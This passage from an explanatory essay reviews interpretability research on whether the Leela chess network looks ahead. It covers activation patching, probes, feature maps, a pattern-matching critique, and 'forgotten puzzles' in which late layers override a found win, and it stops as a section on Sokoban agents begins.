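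The experiments are stronger evidence together than any one is alone, because only the probe is plainly about a future move, and it takes the interventions to establish causes. A reader of the post objected that a large stock of memorised tactical patterns could produce all of these results. Jenner replied that memorised patterns and general look-ahead lie on a continuum, with Leela probably somewhere in the middle, and that the attention heads in particular seem to perform the same function in a wide range of positions.

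### The value head and a newer network

In the first version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy head and called their findings an "existence proof". In the version published at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, they called the findings "clear evidence" and added experiments on the value head, leaving the main numbers unchanged. The new experiments measured the log odds of a win instead of those of the correct move, and gave similar results. For example, disabling L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49. Another attention head, L14H3, seems very important for the value head but not for the policy head.

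Both heads read from the same 15 layers, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it does help show what the third move affects. In Leela's search, the value head's estimates determine which moves the engine rejects. If those estimates already depend on a move two turns ahead, the network that guides the search is also doing some of the search's work.

More independent support comes from Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), who followed the same knight puzzle through BT4, a newer Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained simplified stand-ins for the network's attention and other layers. Each stand-in breaks a layer's work into thousands of *features*, only 30 of which are active on any square, so a person can often tell what a feature responds to. They then mapped the features' influence by removing them one at a time and recording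 how the probability of a move and the strength of later features changed.

The map for the knight move includes features for the h7 pawn's defence of g6, a cluster of features on h4 for an attack by a rook, and a feature in the last layer that passes the information from h4 back to g6. Jenner and colleagues had chosen in advance which squares to compare, but this method could have highlighted features anywhere on the board. It also picked out h4, so the original result is less likely to have depended on the choice of method or network. However, this evidence comes from a single puzzle, and the stand-ins reproduce the layers imperfectly, in some cases capturing little more than 60% of the variation in a layer's output.

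Lin and colleagues also measured where the influential features lie in 1,000 random positions. Deeper in the network, these features are increasingly concentrated on the source and target squares of the network's preferred move. This matches the shift from h4 to g6, although the policy head would cause some convergence like this even without look-ahead.

### How widely the result applies

Jenner told Filan that even among the filtered puzzles, some show no effect, but that where there is an effect it is often large, with a probability of 50% or 60% falling to 10% or less. The team looked at some of the exceptions and found many reasonable, but Jenner accepted that this might not persuade a reader.

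There is less evidence about positions outside the puzzles. In a comment on the post, Jenner gave an informal impression that these mechanisms are much rarer in random positions, and noted that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. In the interview, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead is always running but has little influence when simpler rules are enough to determine the move. If so, look-ahead may contribute little to most of Leela's moves, or to its avoidance of most bad ones.

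The puzzles also contain unusually many sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6. These figures also include equal exchanges. The effects are generally much weaker in the remaining 17% of puzzles. For L12H12 the pattern reverses, and cutting the one link does less damage than cutting all the others. That link may therefore be specific to positions where the player gives up a piece.

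No one yet has a full account of the algorithm. The experiments show where the network holds information about the third move and one route by which that information travels. They don't explain how the network arrives at h4 as a candidate, how it determines that a rook there would give mate, or how it weighs this against its general evaluation of the position. The experiments also follow only the best line, mostly no further than its third move, though Cruz has since examined longer lines.

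### Finding a win and rejecting a blunder

All of these experiments start from a winning move that Leela already prefers and measure how much an intervention weakens that preference. They therefore give evidence about the value-seeking part of planning, in which a future gain raises the probability of the move that leads to it. A sacrifice is a clear example because it looks bad at first but turns out well. A planner's check has to handle the opposite case, a move that looks good at first but turns out badly.

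The corrupted positions come closest to that case. With a piece on h6, the knight sacrifice fails, and Leela's probability for it drops from over 50% to under 10%. The network's output therefore changes with the move's consequences, even though the move itself looks the same. But Jenner and colleagues kept only the changes that had this effect, so their data can't show how often Leela fails to respond to such a change.

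The drop also has two possible explanations. The network may compute that the sacrifice fails and lower the knight move's probability for that reason. Or it may no longer find the mate, in which case the move falls back to the low probability that giving away a knight would normally have. Only the first would be a form of rejection, and patching h4 can't distinguish between them because the corrupted activations would lower the move's probability in either case.

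Positions like the earlier example, where Black refutes the queen's capture on b7 by trapping the queen, could distinguish between these explanations. The capture has a high default probability there, so a network that merely failed to find a gain would still make it. A researcher could take the activations on the square of the trapping move from a position where the trap doesn't work and patch them into one where it does. If the probability of the capture then rose, the network would have been using the future reply to lower it.

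A network could reject a blunder without a full search. In the post, Jenner describes a network that follows one promising line and, if the line turns out badly, falls back on some move that looks safe, without comparing two lines. The experiments on the knight puzzle are compatible with this kind of network, but also with one that looks ahead only to find wins.

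## How far Leela looks, and whether it weighs alternatives and replies

A planner follows many lines of play and tests each against the opponent's best replies. Cruz extended Jenner and colleagues' experiments to longer puzzles and to puzzles with two promising first moves to find out how much of this the network also does.

### Sorting puzzles by where the pieces land

Cruz gives each puzzle a code with one digit per move. Each digit stands for the square where the piece lands, and squares are numbered in order of first use. In the knight puzzle, the knight lands on g6 (square 1), the pawn captures it there (square 1 again) and the rook lands on h4 (square 2), so the code is 112. Cruz leaves out the squares that pieces move from because he found that they made no significant difference to the patching results.

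The code turns out to predict which parts of the network matter:

| Code | What happens | Effect of patching the 3rd move's square | Heads with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strongest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Weaker | None stands out |
| 122 | The opponent moves to a new square and the player captures there | Weakest | None stands out |
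| 111 | All three moves land on one square, as in a series of captures | Can't be separated from the 1st move's | L11H10 and L11H13 |

Head L12H12 carries information from h4 back to g6 in the knight puzzle. Patching its output lowers the log odds of the correct move by an average of 0.73 across the 112 puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 33%. No other head has a larger average effect in any of the four groups.

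### Five and seven moves ahead

For the 5th move, Cruz reused the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues. For the 7th, Cruz relaxed the filter and found about 2,200 suitable puzzles among roughly 4 million from Lichess. The weak comparison network could now give the first move a probability of up to 20% and no longer had to find the opponent's reply. Leela still had to give each of the first three moves a probability of at least 50%, but the stated criteria don't cover the later moves. Leela might therefore not play the whole line in some of these puzzles, and then there would be no reason to expect the line's last moves in its activations.

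Patching the 5th move's square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the player gives up a piece on one square, gives up another on a second square and then lands on a third. The effect is moderate in 11234 puzzles and almost disappears in 11233 puzzles, where the 5th move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. The last three moves of these puzzles follow the patterns 112, 123 and 122 respectively, so the effects have the same order as in the table, but two moves later. Cruz therefore suggests that the network handles near and distant moves with similar mechanisms. The repeated order is also modest evidence that the network has not memorised each tactic separately, because separate memories would have no obvious reason to share an order. For the 7th move, the effects are small and the order holds only in part.

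Probes give similar results. Their accuracy falls as the move gets further away, and for the 7th move it is only slightly better than with a network of random weights. Cruz writes in a summary that the model can process information up to seven moves ahead (four by the player and three by the opponent), but the evidence for the 7th move is weak.

In 11223 and 11234 puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the 5th move's square directly to the 1st move's, and in three groups of seven-move puzzles it carries a little from the 7th. But in 12334 puzzles it mostly carries information from the 3rd move, not the 5th as Cruz's hypothesis predicts. In two of the seven-move groups, it connects squares whose role Cruz couldn't identify.

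Two other heads, L12H17 and L13H3, do similar work. L12H17 matters mainly in longer puzzles that don't end in checkmate, whereas L12H12 matters most in those that do. L13H3 has a weaker effect. Sandmann and colleagues retested these heads on puzzles where Leela finds the right move in its middle layers but plays another. In 2,068 of these puzzles, patching showed look-ahead, and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the L12H12 link from the 3rd move to the 1st removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, and cutting the L13H3 link as well raised this to 44.4%. L13H3 is therefore partly a backup, which helps explain why cutting the L12H12 link alone often does little. The roles of L11H10 and L11H13 are less clear. Patching their whole output affects some puzzles, but neither Cruz nor Sandmann and colleagues found that they carry much information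 between the squares of a line.

### Two candidate lines

To see whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles where it gives two first moves, 1A and 1B, a probability of at least 30% each. After either one, Leela had to give at least 70% to a single reply and then at least 70% to a single follow-up, 3A or 3B. Moves 1A, 1B, 3A and 3B had to land on four different squares, one of the lines had to be the puzzle's solution, and the solution couldn't be a checkmate. Of 4,062,423 puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

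Cruz then changed each position to make both first moves worse, and patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Patching the landing square of 1B made Leela more likely to play 1A, and patching that of 1A made it more likely to play 1B. Patching the square of 3B often made 1A more likely too, so damaging the network's information about a later move in one line shifted its choice towards the first move of the other. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and the four groups that Cruz plotted contain only 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

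The result is good evidence that the network looks ahead along two lines in the same position. It is harder to tell whether the network compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Suppose Leela gives 1A and 1B 45% each and the remaining moves 10% together. If patching lowers the raw score of 1B by 1 and changes no other score, the final step that turns scores into probabilities raises 1A to 63% by itself. A more direct test would be to measure the raw score of 1A. If that rose when the other line lost its follow-up, the layers before the final step would have to be relating the two lines to each other.

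Cruz's other results suggest that Leela processes the two lines mostly in parallel. In the 609 puzzles, L12H12 carried information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, with little crossing between the lines. Cruz saw some crossing only in hand-made positions with two different checkmates, and in these Leela sometimes played neither mate.

Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4, the newer Leela network. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on its probability, then calculated what share of all the listed features were on both lists. The average was 7%. It fell to 1.6% where the network strongly preferred one move, and rose to 13.7% where both moves started from the same square. Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17%. In positions with a strong preference, removing a feature on one list changed later features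 on the same list by 67% on average and those on the other by 2%. Some of this separation follows from the design, since the policy head scores every move from the squares where it starts and ends. The separation is also consistent with a network that scores each move without working out where it leads.

Jenner told Filan about a more direct test of whether the network compares moves. The team set up a few positions in which either of two first moves would start a winning attack. When they disrupted one of the moves inside the network, its estimate of the outcome stayed high. When they disrupted both, the estimate fell by more than the two separate effects combined. A planner that takes the value of the best available line would behave this way, because one winning line is enough. But the team could not find a rigorous way to extend the test to many positions, and never published it.

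Cruz's experiment is evidence that the network performs the first of the three steps of search, generating several plans. The policy head always performs some form of the third, choosing one. Only the unpublished test suggests that the network combines the values of different lines, and none of the experiments concerns a line that the network considers and then rejects because it loses.

### The opponent's replies

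Checking a chess move means looking for a reply that refutes it. The evidence that the network uses such replies is weaker than the evidence that it uses the player's own future moves. Jenner and colleagues found little effect from patching the squares of the 2nd move, which is the opponent's first reply. Cruz later found no group of puzzles in which the opponent's 2nd or 4th move in the sequence had a significant direct effect when it landed on a square where no other move landed.

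Leela's activations do seem to contain information about replies. In 12345 puzzles, Cruz's probes decoded the landing squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, generally best after layer 13. Part of this doesn't depend on the network's training, because probes trained on a network with random weights also did noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones. But if training put information about replies into the activations, it is odd that patching reveals so little use of it, though there are several possible reasons.

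The replies may be too obvious to need much computation, since the original filter kept only puzzles with a predictable first reply. But Cruz's seven-move puzzles didn't have to meet this condition, and no filter kept the 4th move obvious in any of the longer puzzles. The effect was missing in these cases too. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because most tactical puzzles consist of forced moves from start to finish.

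Jenner and colleagues offer another explanation, based on what they measured, which was the fall in the winning move's probability. If patching makes the network lose track of the opponent's best reply, the winning move should look at least as good as before, so there is no reason for its probability to fall. A refuted move, such as the queen's capture on b7, should become more likely, but these experiments tracked winning moves.

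Patching can reveal only information that differs between the two versions of a position. In the knight puzzle, an extra piece on h6 stops the mate, but Black would still answer the knight move by capturing with the pawn. If the network represents that reply in the same way in both versions, exchanging those activations changes nothing, even if the network relies on them heavily. To test for this reliance, a researcher would need pairs of positions in which the reply differs.

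Cruz suggests instead that the network encodes replies less directly than the player's moves, perhaps in a form that patching one square at a time would miss. This would fit one of the probe results, in which the opponent's 4th move was harder to read than the player's 5th, although the 4th comes sooner. A program that worked through the line one move at a time would need the 4th move before it could choose the 5th. The network may instead recognise a 5th move that works against most replies, or store the 4th in a form the probe reads poorly. The network may also make no use of the information about replies that the probes detect.

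Lin and colleagues edited one feature in BT4 in a position where White's queen can capture a pawn on h7 and give checkmate. Black has a rook on f7, but a knight on g7 blocks its path to h7. The feature, in the network's first layer, marks squares that an enemy rook guards along its row, and here it was active on g7 but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook could capture the queen there. The probability of the queen move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, and four later features on h7 switched off, including one that marks it as a target for the queen.

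Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing the network refuting a move. The possibility of an enemy capture made a strong move less likely, through features related to that move. But the edited feature is a map of the squares the rook currently guards, so the network may not need look-ahead to compute it. Many blunders fail simply because an enemy piece can capture on the landing square. Detecting a reply that traps the queen two moves later would take more than a map of guarded squares. The edit was also made in only one position.

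A few of Lin and colleagues' other examples involve the opponent's plans. In one, Black threatens mate on h7 with queen and rook, and the network chooses a knight move that guards the square. The most influential features include one that marks h7 as a square the knight can defend and another that passes this information to the square where the knight lands. The network seems to take the threat into account before it chooses a move, which is part of avoiding bad ones. In another example, BT4 gives 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage, and they interpret part of the map of influences as Black's likely answer with the queen. These are single cases, though, and interpreting the features depends partly on human judgement.

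### The case for pattern recognition

The reader who had suggested that memorised tactics could explain the original results tested this idea later in 2024. The reader argued that Leela recognises patterns that span several moves. Each pattern includes the condition that certain pieces will be able to reach certain squares later, so future squares would matter in experiments even if the network calculated nothing. In practice, a general procedure for looking ahead should work in unfamiliar positions, whereas a stock of patterns would need many versions of each tactic to cope with them.

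The sceptic therefore used composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games and are designed to be hard to guess. Of 193,704 problems from a German chess composition association's website, 54,424 had normal rules and a solution that the engine Stockfish confirmed. In many of these, White wins easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to look for. So the sceptic kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten turns.

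Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the forced mates. If it found mates by calculating, longer ones should be harder, but it solved them more often than short ones. The sceptic also looked at the value head, reasoning that a network that had found a forced mate should be confident of winning. The value head gave White a winning chance of about 40% in the mates Leela solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. Where White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to around zero even though Leela had picked the winning move. The sceptic concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but accepted that a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead would also fit the results.

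Jenner answered that the problems were probably too hard. Leela might often choose the right first move because it looks natural, without computing why it wins, and in that case the value head's output shouldn't be expected to reflect the win. The original study had used its weak network to filter out such puzzles. The sceptic had considered doing the same but expected people to object that a larger network would naturally also fail puzzles chosen because a small one failed them.

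Later results weaken two of the sceptic's arguments. Lin and colleagues found that BT4's accuracy on mates from Lichess falls with length, from 99.6% for mate in one to 89.0% for mate in three and 70.7% for mate in five. Neither this trend nor the opposite one in the composed problems settles whether BT4 calculates. The trend in the composed problems may be a product of the genre, as the sceptic suggested, because the composer of a short mate has to put most of the surprise into the first move. The Lichess trend is poor evidence for calculation because longer patterns are presumably rarer in training and harder to learn, and longer puzzles also offer more chances to fail if a solution counts only when every move is right.

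The value head may lack confidence even when Leela has found the mate, because its estimate may reflect the chance that Leela plays another move. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimate for a position with the average of its estimates after each legal move, weighted by the probability that Leela gives the move. The two were close. In the puzzles that Leela solves, the direct estimate of the chance of winning averaged 63.0% and the weighted one 70.4%. Suppose that Leela gives a mating move a probability of 40% and that every other move fails to win. A value head that followed this rule would put White's chances at about 40%, even if it rated the position after the mating move as a certain win. Since the sceptic selected problems with only one winning move, this could account for much of the value head's lack of confidence.

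Sandmann and colleagues also found a much larger gap than the sceptic's 40% and 30%. In puzzles where the right move appears in the middle layers but Leela plays another, the direct estimate averaged 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in puzzles it solved. This fits Jenner's view that better-chosen puzzles would show a closer connection between finding the move and a high estimate of winning. However, the two sets contain different positions, so the gap doesn't show that finding the move caused the higher estimate.

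The sceptic's results limit how general Leela's look-ahead can be. In unfamiliar positions, Leela often finds a winning move without identifying it as winning, so a correct first move alone is weak evidence of calculation. Jenner's and Cruz's interventions can't rule out that Leela is matching patterns that span several moves, and Cruz accepts that the results don't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

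The two sides ended up not far apart. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The sceptic proposed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate, since a general look-ahead procedure should adapt to them quickly. Jenner expected Leela to learn them faster than a new network would, but mostly because of something closer to pattern recognition, so the test might not distinguish between the two views.

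How well Leela rejects bad moves depends heavily on where it falls between these extremes. A network that works out replies should detect an unfamiliar refutation, while one that relies on stored patterns would reject the kinds of blunder seen in training but might assign high probability to others. The composed problems would be a good test of this difference, but the sceptic used them only to measure how often Leela finds a win.

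## Chess positions where look-ahead finds the right move and the network plays another

In most experiments so far, Leela plays the right move and researchers try to prevent it from doing so. Sandmann and colleagues studied positions where the right move ranks first partway through the network but drops from first place before the output. In the November 2026 revision of their study, they conclude that the late layers favour cautious moves, and that this preference can override a win the network has already found. The preference might be a remnant of the search's ability to reject bad moves, or a substitute for it that takes less computation.

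### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's policy head normally takes the last layer's activations as input. To find out which move an earlier layer's activations would produce, Sandmann and colleagues adapted the *logit lens*, a method from language model research that sends a middle layer's activations straight to the output head. This works because each layer adds its results to a running total, so the total after layer 8, for example, is already roughly in the form the output head normally receives.

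Leela's layers also rescale the running total each time they add to it, and activations that skip this step don't fit the policy head. Sandmann and colleagues therefore passed the activations through the later layers but zeroed everything those layers would add, leaving only the rescaling. They also removed the constants that come with each rescaling, though keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The method involves no training, which matters because a decoder trained to reproduce the network's final move would tend to hide disagreements between the layers.

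The result is a probability for every legal move after each layer. Sandmann and colleagues turned these readings into chess players and ran a tournament. On the tournament's own scale, the player that reads the input before the first layer is rated 351. Ratings stay near 1,000 through the middle layers, then reach 1,356 after layer 12 and 1,670 after layer 13. The full network, which adds only layer 14, is rated 2,268. A player rated about 600 points higher than its opponent should score about 97%, so the last layer greatly improves Leela's play overall, even though many right moves also disappear there.

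### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one where the right first move ranks first after some earlier layer but not in the output. In one example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, which gives check and forces mate. The capture's probability is 60% after layer 11 and 88% after layer 12, then falls to 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the output. The network's first choice, at 37%, is to retreat the queen to c8. The engine Stockfish rates Black almost five pawns behind after this prudent-looking retreat, and every other move except the capture also loses.

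To collect such cases, Sandmann and colleagues started from the same Lichess puzzles and filters as Jenner and colleagues. They left out mates in one, although some of those are also forgotten puzzles. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves, so it can finish the line once the first move has been played. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined, including smaller networks and other generations.

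In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network instead plays a *quiet* move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

When Sandmann and colleagues evaluated the positions that result from different moves, the value head rated the one after the right move higher in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, its average estimate of the chance of winning rose from 21.6% before the right move to 75.6% after it. In the queen example, the estimate rose from 1.4% to 99.8%. A search would compare the resulting positions, but the raw policy chooses a move without doing so.

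### Had the network really found the move?

The correct move ranking first in a middle layer doesn't prove that the network calculated anything. In the queen example, the capture on f1 already ranks first after layer 0, with 46% of the probability. At that point, four queen captures together have 98%, and three of them simply lose the queen. The early layers seem to favour captures in general, and in puzzles a capture will often happen to be right.

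Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. The results resemble those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects:

- The third move's landing square has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. The effect fades after layer 11, as the information moves to the first move's square.
- In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the single link in head L12H12 from the third move's square to the first's does more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. In the queen example, it lowers the capture's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.
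- Probes decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, so these positions may simply be harder to read.

Sandmann and colleagues count look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square does more damage than 95% of the same patches on random squares. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could patch, 85.9% meet this standard. But look-ahead can be present without being the reason the right move ranked first.

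The evidence that the network needed look-ahead covers fewer puzzles. In 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after layer 13. Cutting the look-ahead links in L12H12 and its partial backup L13H3 removed the right move from first place in 32.2% of these, compared with 8.4% when the strongest other link in each head was cut. Sandmann and colleagues regard 32.2% as a lower bound, since information can also travel by other routes. So in roughly a quarter to a third of these puzzles, there is solid evidence that the network calculated the right move and then lost it. In some of the rest, the early preference for captures could be the whole explanation.

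The queen example looks like a real calculation. Between layers 11 and 12, the probability of the winning capture rises from 60% to 88%, while the queen's losing captures fall from 23% to 3% on h2 and from 6% to 2% on g3. A general preference for captures would not raise the winning capture and lower the losing ones, and L12H12 is in layer 12, where this change occurs.

### From attack to caution

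To find out what replaces the right moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favours. They used Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 that scores a position by adding up hand-written terms for material, king safety, threats and so on. For each legal move, they calculated how much the move changes a term. They then averaged these changes, weighting each move by the probability a layer gives it:

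preference(c, ℓ) = Σ π_ℓ(m) × (c(s′) − c(s))

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m after layer ℓ, c(s) is the value of term c before the move, and c(s′) is its value afterwards. Suppose a layer gives 60% probability to a move that improves king safety by 0.3 pawns and 40% to one that worsens it by 0.1. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14 pawns.

Sandmann and colleagues applied this measure to 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Because the positions came from games rather than puzzles, the shift is part of how the network plays in general.

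Sandmann and colleagues call this learned leaning a "safety prior". "Safety" here means only guarding the king, keeping pieces, avoiding sacrifices and preferring quiet moves, and such cautious moves can lose. *Cautious-play prior* is a less misleading name, because the leaning is not a safety check and has nothing to do with forbidden actions or harm outside the game.

The shift toward caution doesn't by itself explain the forgotten puzzles. The late layers play much better chess than the early ones, and better players launch fewer unsound attacks, so the shift could also come from stronger play. To show that caution makes the network reject the right moves, Sandmann and colleagues had to reduce the caution and see whether the network then played them.

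### Steering against caution

They did this by *steering*, which means adding a fixed direction to the network's activations while it runs. For a term such as the opponent's threats, they calculated which small change to the activations after a given layer would most increase the full network's preference for that term. They averaged the answer over all 64 squares and 10,000 ordinary positions, then scaled it to length 1. The steered activations on each square are

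h′ = h + α × n × v

where h is the original activations, v is the direction, n is the average length of the activations in that layer, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes against the preference.

The best setting was α = −0.5 after layer 13, in the direction for the opponent's threats, which makes the network give less weight to reducing those threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The added vector is half as long as the activations, but a large disturbance alone doesn't explain most of the gain, because 50 random directions, each at its own best strength, helped far less.

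Choosing the best of many settings also tends to exaggerate the effect. To guard against this, Sandmann and colleagues chose the strength on a random half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half, over 200 random splits. When they chose the term and the layer this way too, they got a term for threats or king safety in every split, and the solve rate was nearly the same.

With one fixed setting on the whole set, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. Excluding 53 puzzles that were also in the general set, the same setting recovered 71.7% of the filtered set of forgotten puzzles. The filtered set was not used to choose the setting, so this is a fair test of whether the effect carries over.

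Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the right move had never ranked first after any layer. In these puzzles, steering could not have restored an earlier first choice, so it may work partly by pushing the network towards captures and checks, which are usually right in puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a push towards forcing moves explains the gain from steering. They measured how closely each of 31 terms is linked to captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves. Terms with a closer link steered somewhat better, with correlations of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the overall solve rate. But three of the four terms for threats and king safety worked better than the link predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other terms. The fourth, the player's own king safety, was only slightly above the prediction. The push towards forcing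 moves therefore probably explains part of the gain, but not all of it.

Steering the network after layer 2 towards attacking the opponent's king worked nearly as well, with a solve rate of 92.1%, although it lost 186 puzzles. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. This suggests that even early steering works mainly by weakening the last layer's override of the right move, not by helping the network find it.

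Sandmann and colleagues haven't identified the components responsible. The last layer's feed-forward block may be partly responsible, since it processes each square separately and produces far larger outputs than the blocks before it. Using sparse replacements like those Lin and colleagues built for BT4, researchers could look for features in the last layer that make the network less likely to play a winning sacrifice, and remove them one at a time.

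The causal evidence has two other limits. All the steering and look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles used one network, so the cause of the override may differ in the other networks. The Stockfish terms are hand-made and cover only one move ahead, and the network may represent caution quite differently.

### What the search would have taught

The network might have learned these mistakes from its training labels, if the search that produced the labels also preferred quiet moves in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running Leela's self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate the network's training data.

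The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, which had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network's median probability for that move was 26.2% after layer 13 and 15.9% in the output. Measured by the training loss, the layer 13 reading was closer to the search's label than the output was in 77.5% of these puzzles, compared with 7.3% of solved puzzles.

The labels therefore don't explain the override. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in training. If they had, the network would have been trained to play the right move. The cautious-play prior presumably works well on the positions the network did learn from, but the network fails to generalise from the teacher's choices and applies the prior here too, where it is wrong.

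The comparison is slightly imperfect because the search used the network under study, whereas the network's training labels came from searches by an earlier model, which might have judged some positions differently. Still, the search succeeded even though it started from probabilities that underrate the right move, so the result doesn't depend on favourable priors. It did depend on the value head. In 49 puzzles the search's label missed the right move, mostly because the value head rated the position after that move as losing.

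In actual play, Leela usually has a search to correct the policy. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much it needs by limiting the number of *nodes*, or positions in the search tree. They also ran the engine with the policy read from layer 13, leaving the value head unchanged:

| Search limit (nodes) | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, layer 13 policy | Solved puzzles still solved, layer 13 policy |
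|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

Searching 8 nodes recovers just over half of the forgotten puzzles, but recovering 92% takes 128 nodes. The last layer increases the amount of search needed on these puzzles. With the normal policy, the engine needs 32 nodes to do slightly better than it does with 8 nodes and the layer 13 policy. On puzzles that the network normally solves, the last layer helps, but searching 8 nodes makes up for almost all of the benefit lost without it.

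Sandmann and colleagues argue that an override like this would be more visible in a system without such a search. They extend the argument to language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning, which samples complete chains of reasoning and makes the successful ones more likely. If a learned bias keeps the right chain from being sampled, training cannot reward it. A tree search, however, can still reach an underrated move and pass its value back. The experiments cover only chess, so the extension to language models remains an analogy.

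### Caution in place of a check

The search rejects an unsound sacrifice because it finds the reply that refutes it. Since most sacrifices in ordinary games are probably unsound, a network could match most of the labels by generally avoiding sacrifices, without looking for the refutation. It would then have learned a bias against sacrifices instead of the search's verification. Sandmann and colleagues don't make this claim, but several of their results support it.

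In the forgotten puzzles, a cautious player would decline the sacrifice, but the search plays it after finding that no reply refutes it. The network chooses other moves, which are often no safer. In the queen example, it passes up a forced mate for a retreat that loses. On average, it assigns 27.0% of its probability in these puzzles to moves that leave the player more than two pawns behind, by Stockfish's evaluation, and only 16.9% to the solution. A check on consequences should have counted against those losing moves.

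In these positions, the network behaves as if a type of move that is sometimes dangerous were always dangerous. It avoids such a move even when it is clearly safe, and would play a worse one instead.

One puzzle that the network solves suggests that the late layers do more than this. Black can sacrifice a knight on g3 and then give mate with a rook on h6. Black also has a tempting queen check on g1, which loses the queen for nothing. After layer 9, the queen check leads with 49%, and the sacrifice has 19%. In the output, the check has 0.3% and the sacrifice 88%. A simple dislike of risk would have lowered both moves, but the late layers lowered only the unsound one, which is closer to rejecting a blunder. They may have computed the refutation or recognised a familiar pattern, and a single position can't settle which.

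The last layer also improves Leela's play by about 600 rating points, which would be surprising if it only added caution. The network may therefore combine some ability to detect refutations with a bias toward cautious play that matters most when the outcome is unclear. If so, it would be too strong to say that the bias replaces the planner's check, because the network would still perform part of that check.

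In the forgotten puzzles, the network finds a winning move but doesn't play it, for no good reason. This counts against the simple view that only value-seeking survives distillation, which predicts that the network will play attractive moves too readily because nothing is left to suppress them. Imitation evidently can produce something that suppresses attractive moves, sometimes strongly enough to override value-seeking. But this suppression is much less useful than a check if it can't distinguish a sound sacrifice from an unsound one.

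The data can't show how well the last layer distinguishes good sacrifices from bad ones, because every forgotten puzzle has a right move that the network wrongly gives up, and there are no cases where the last layer correctly suppresses a bad sacrifice. The 129 puzzles that steering lost suggest that caution sometimes helps, but they are too few and too selected to show how often.

A researcher could fill the gap by running the earlier matched-pair test on sacrifices. If the last layer lowers the probability of the sound and the unsound sacrifice about equally, the network is applying a general prior toward cautious play. If it lowers mainly the unsound one, the network is detecting something about the consequences. The researcher could also use steering to weaken the cautious-play prior. A network with no other safeguard would then start to play unsound sacrifices as well as sound ones,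 while a network with a working check would still not play the unsound ones.

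## Plans inside Sokoban agents trained without a planner

Unlike Leela's network, the Sokoban agents had no planner to imitate. Their plans are easier to study than Leela's because a Sokoban plan covers a whole level and a researcher can draw it on the board as arrows.

### A game of irreversible pushes

A level is an 8 by 8 grid of squares, some of them walls, with four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the next square has no wall or box. The player can't pull boxes.

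To push a box to the left, the player has to stand on its right. A box in a corner has walls on two neighbouring sides, so the player can never get behind it to push it out. For the same reason, a box against a straight wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, so the level is lost unless there is a free target along that wall.

Other mistakes take longer to show. Suppose a corridor has a target at its entrance with a box beside it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Like the queen's capture on b7 in the chess example, the push looks good at first but fails later.

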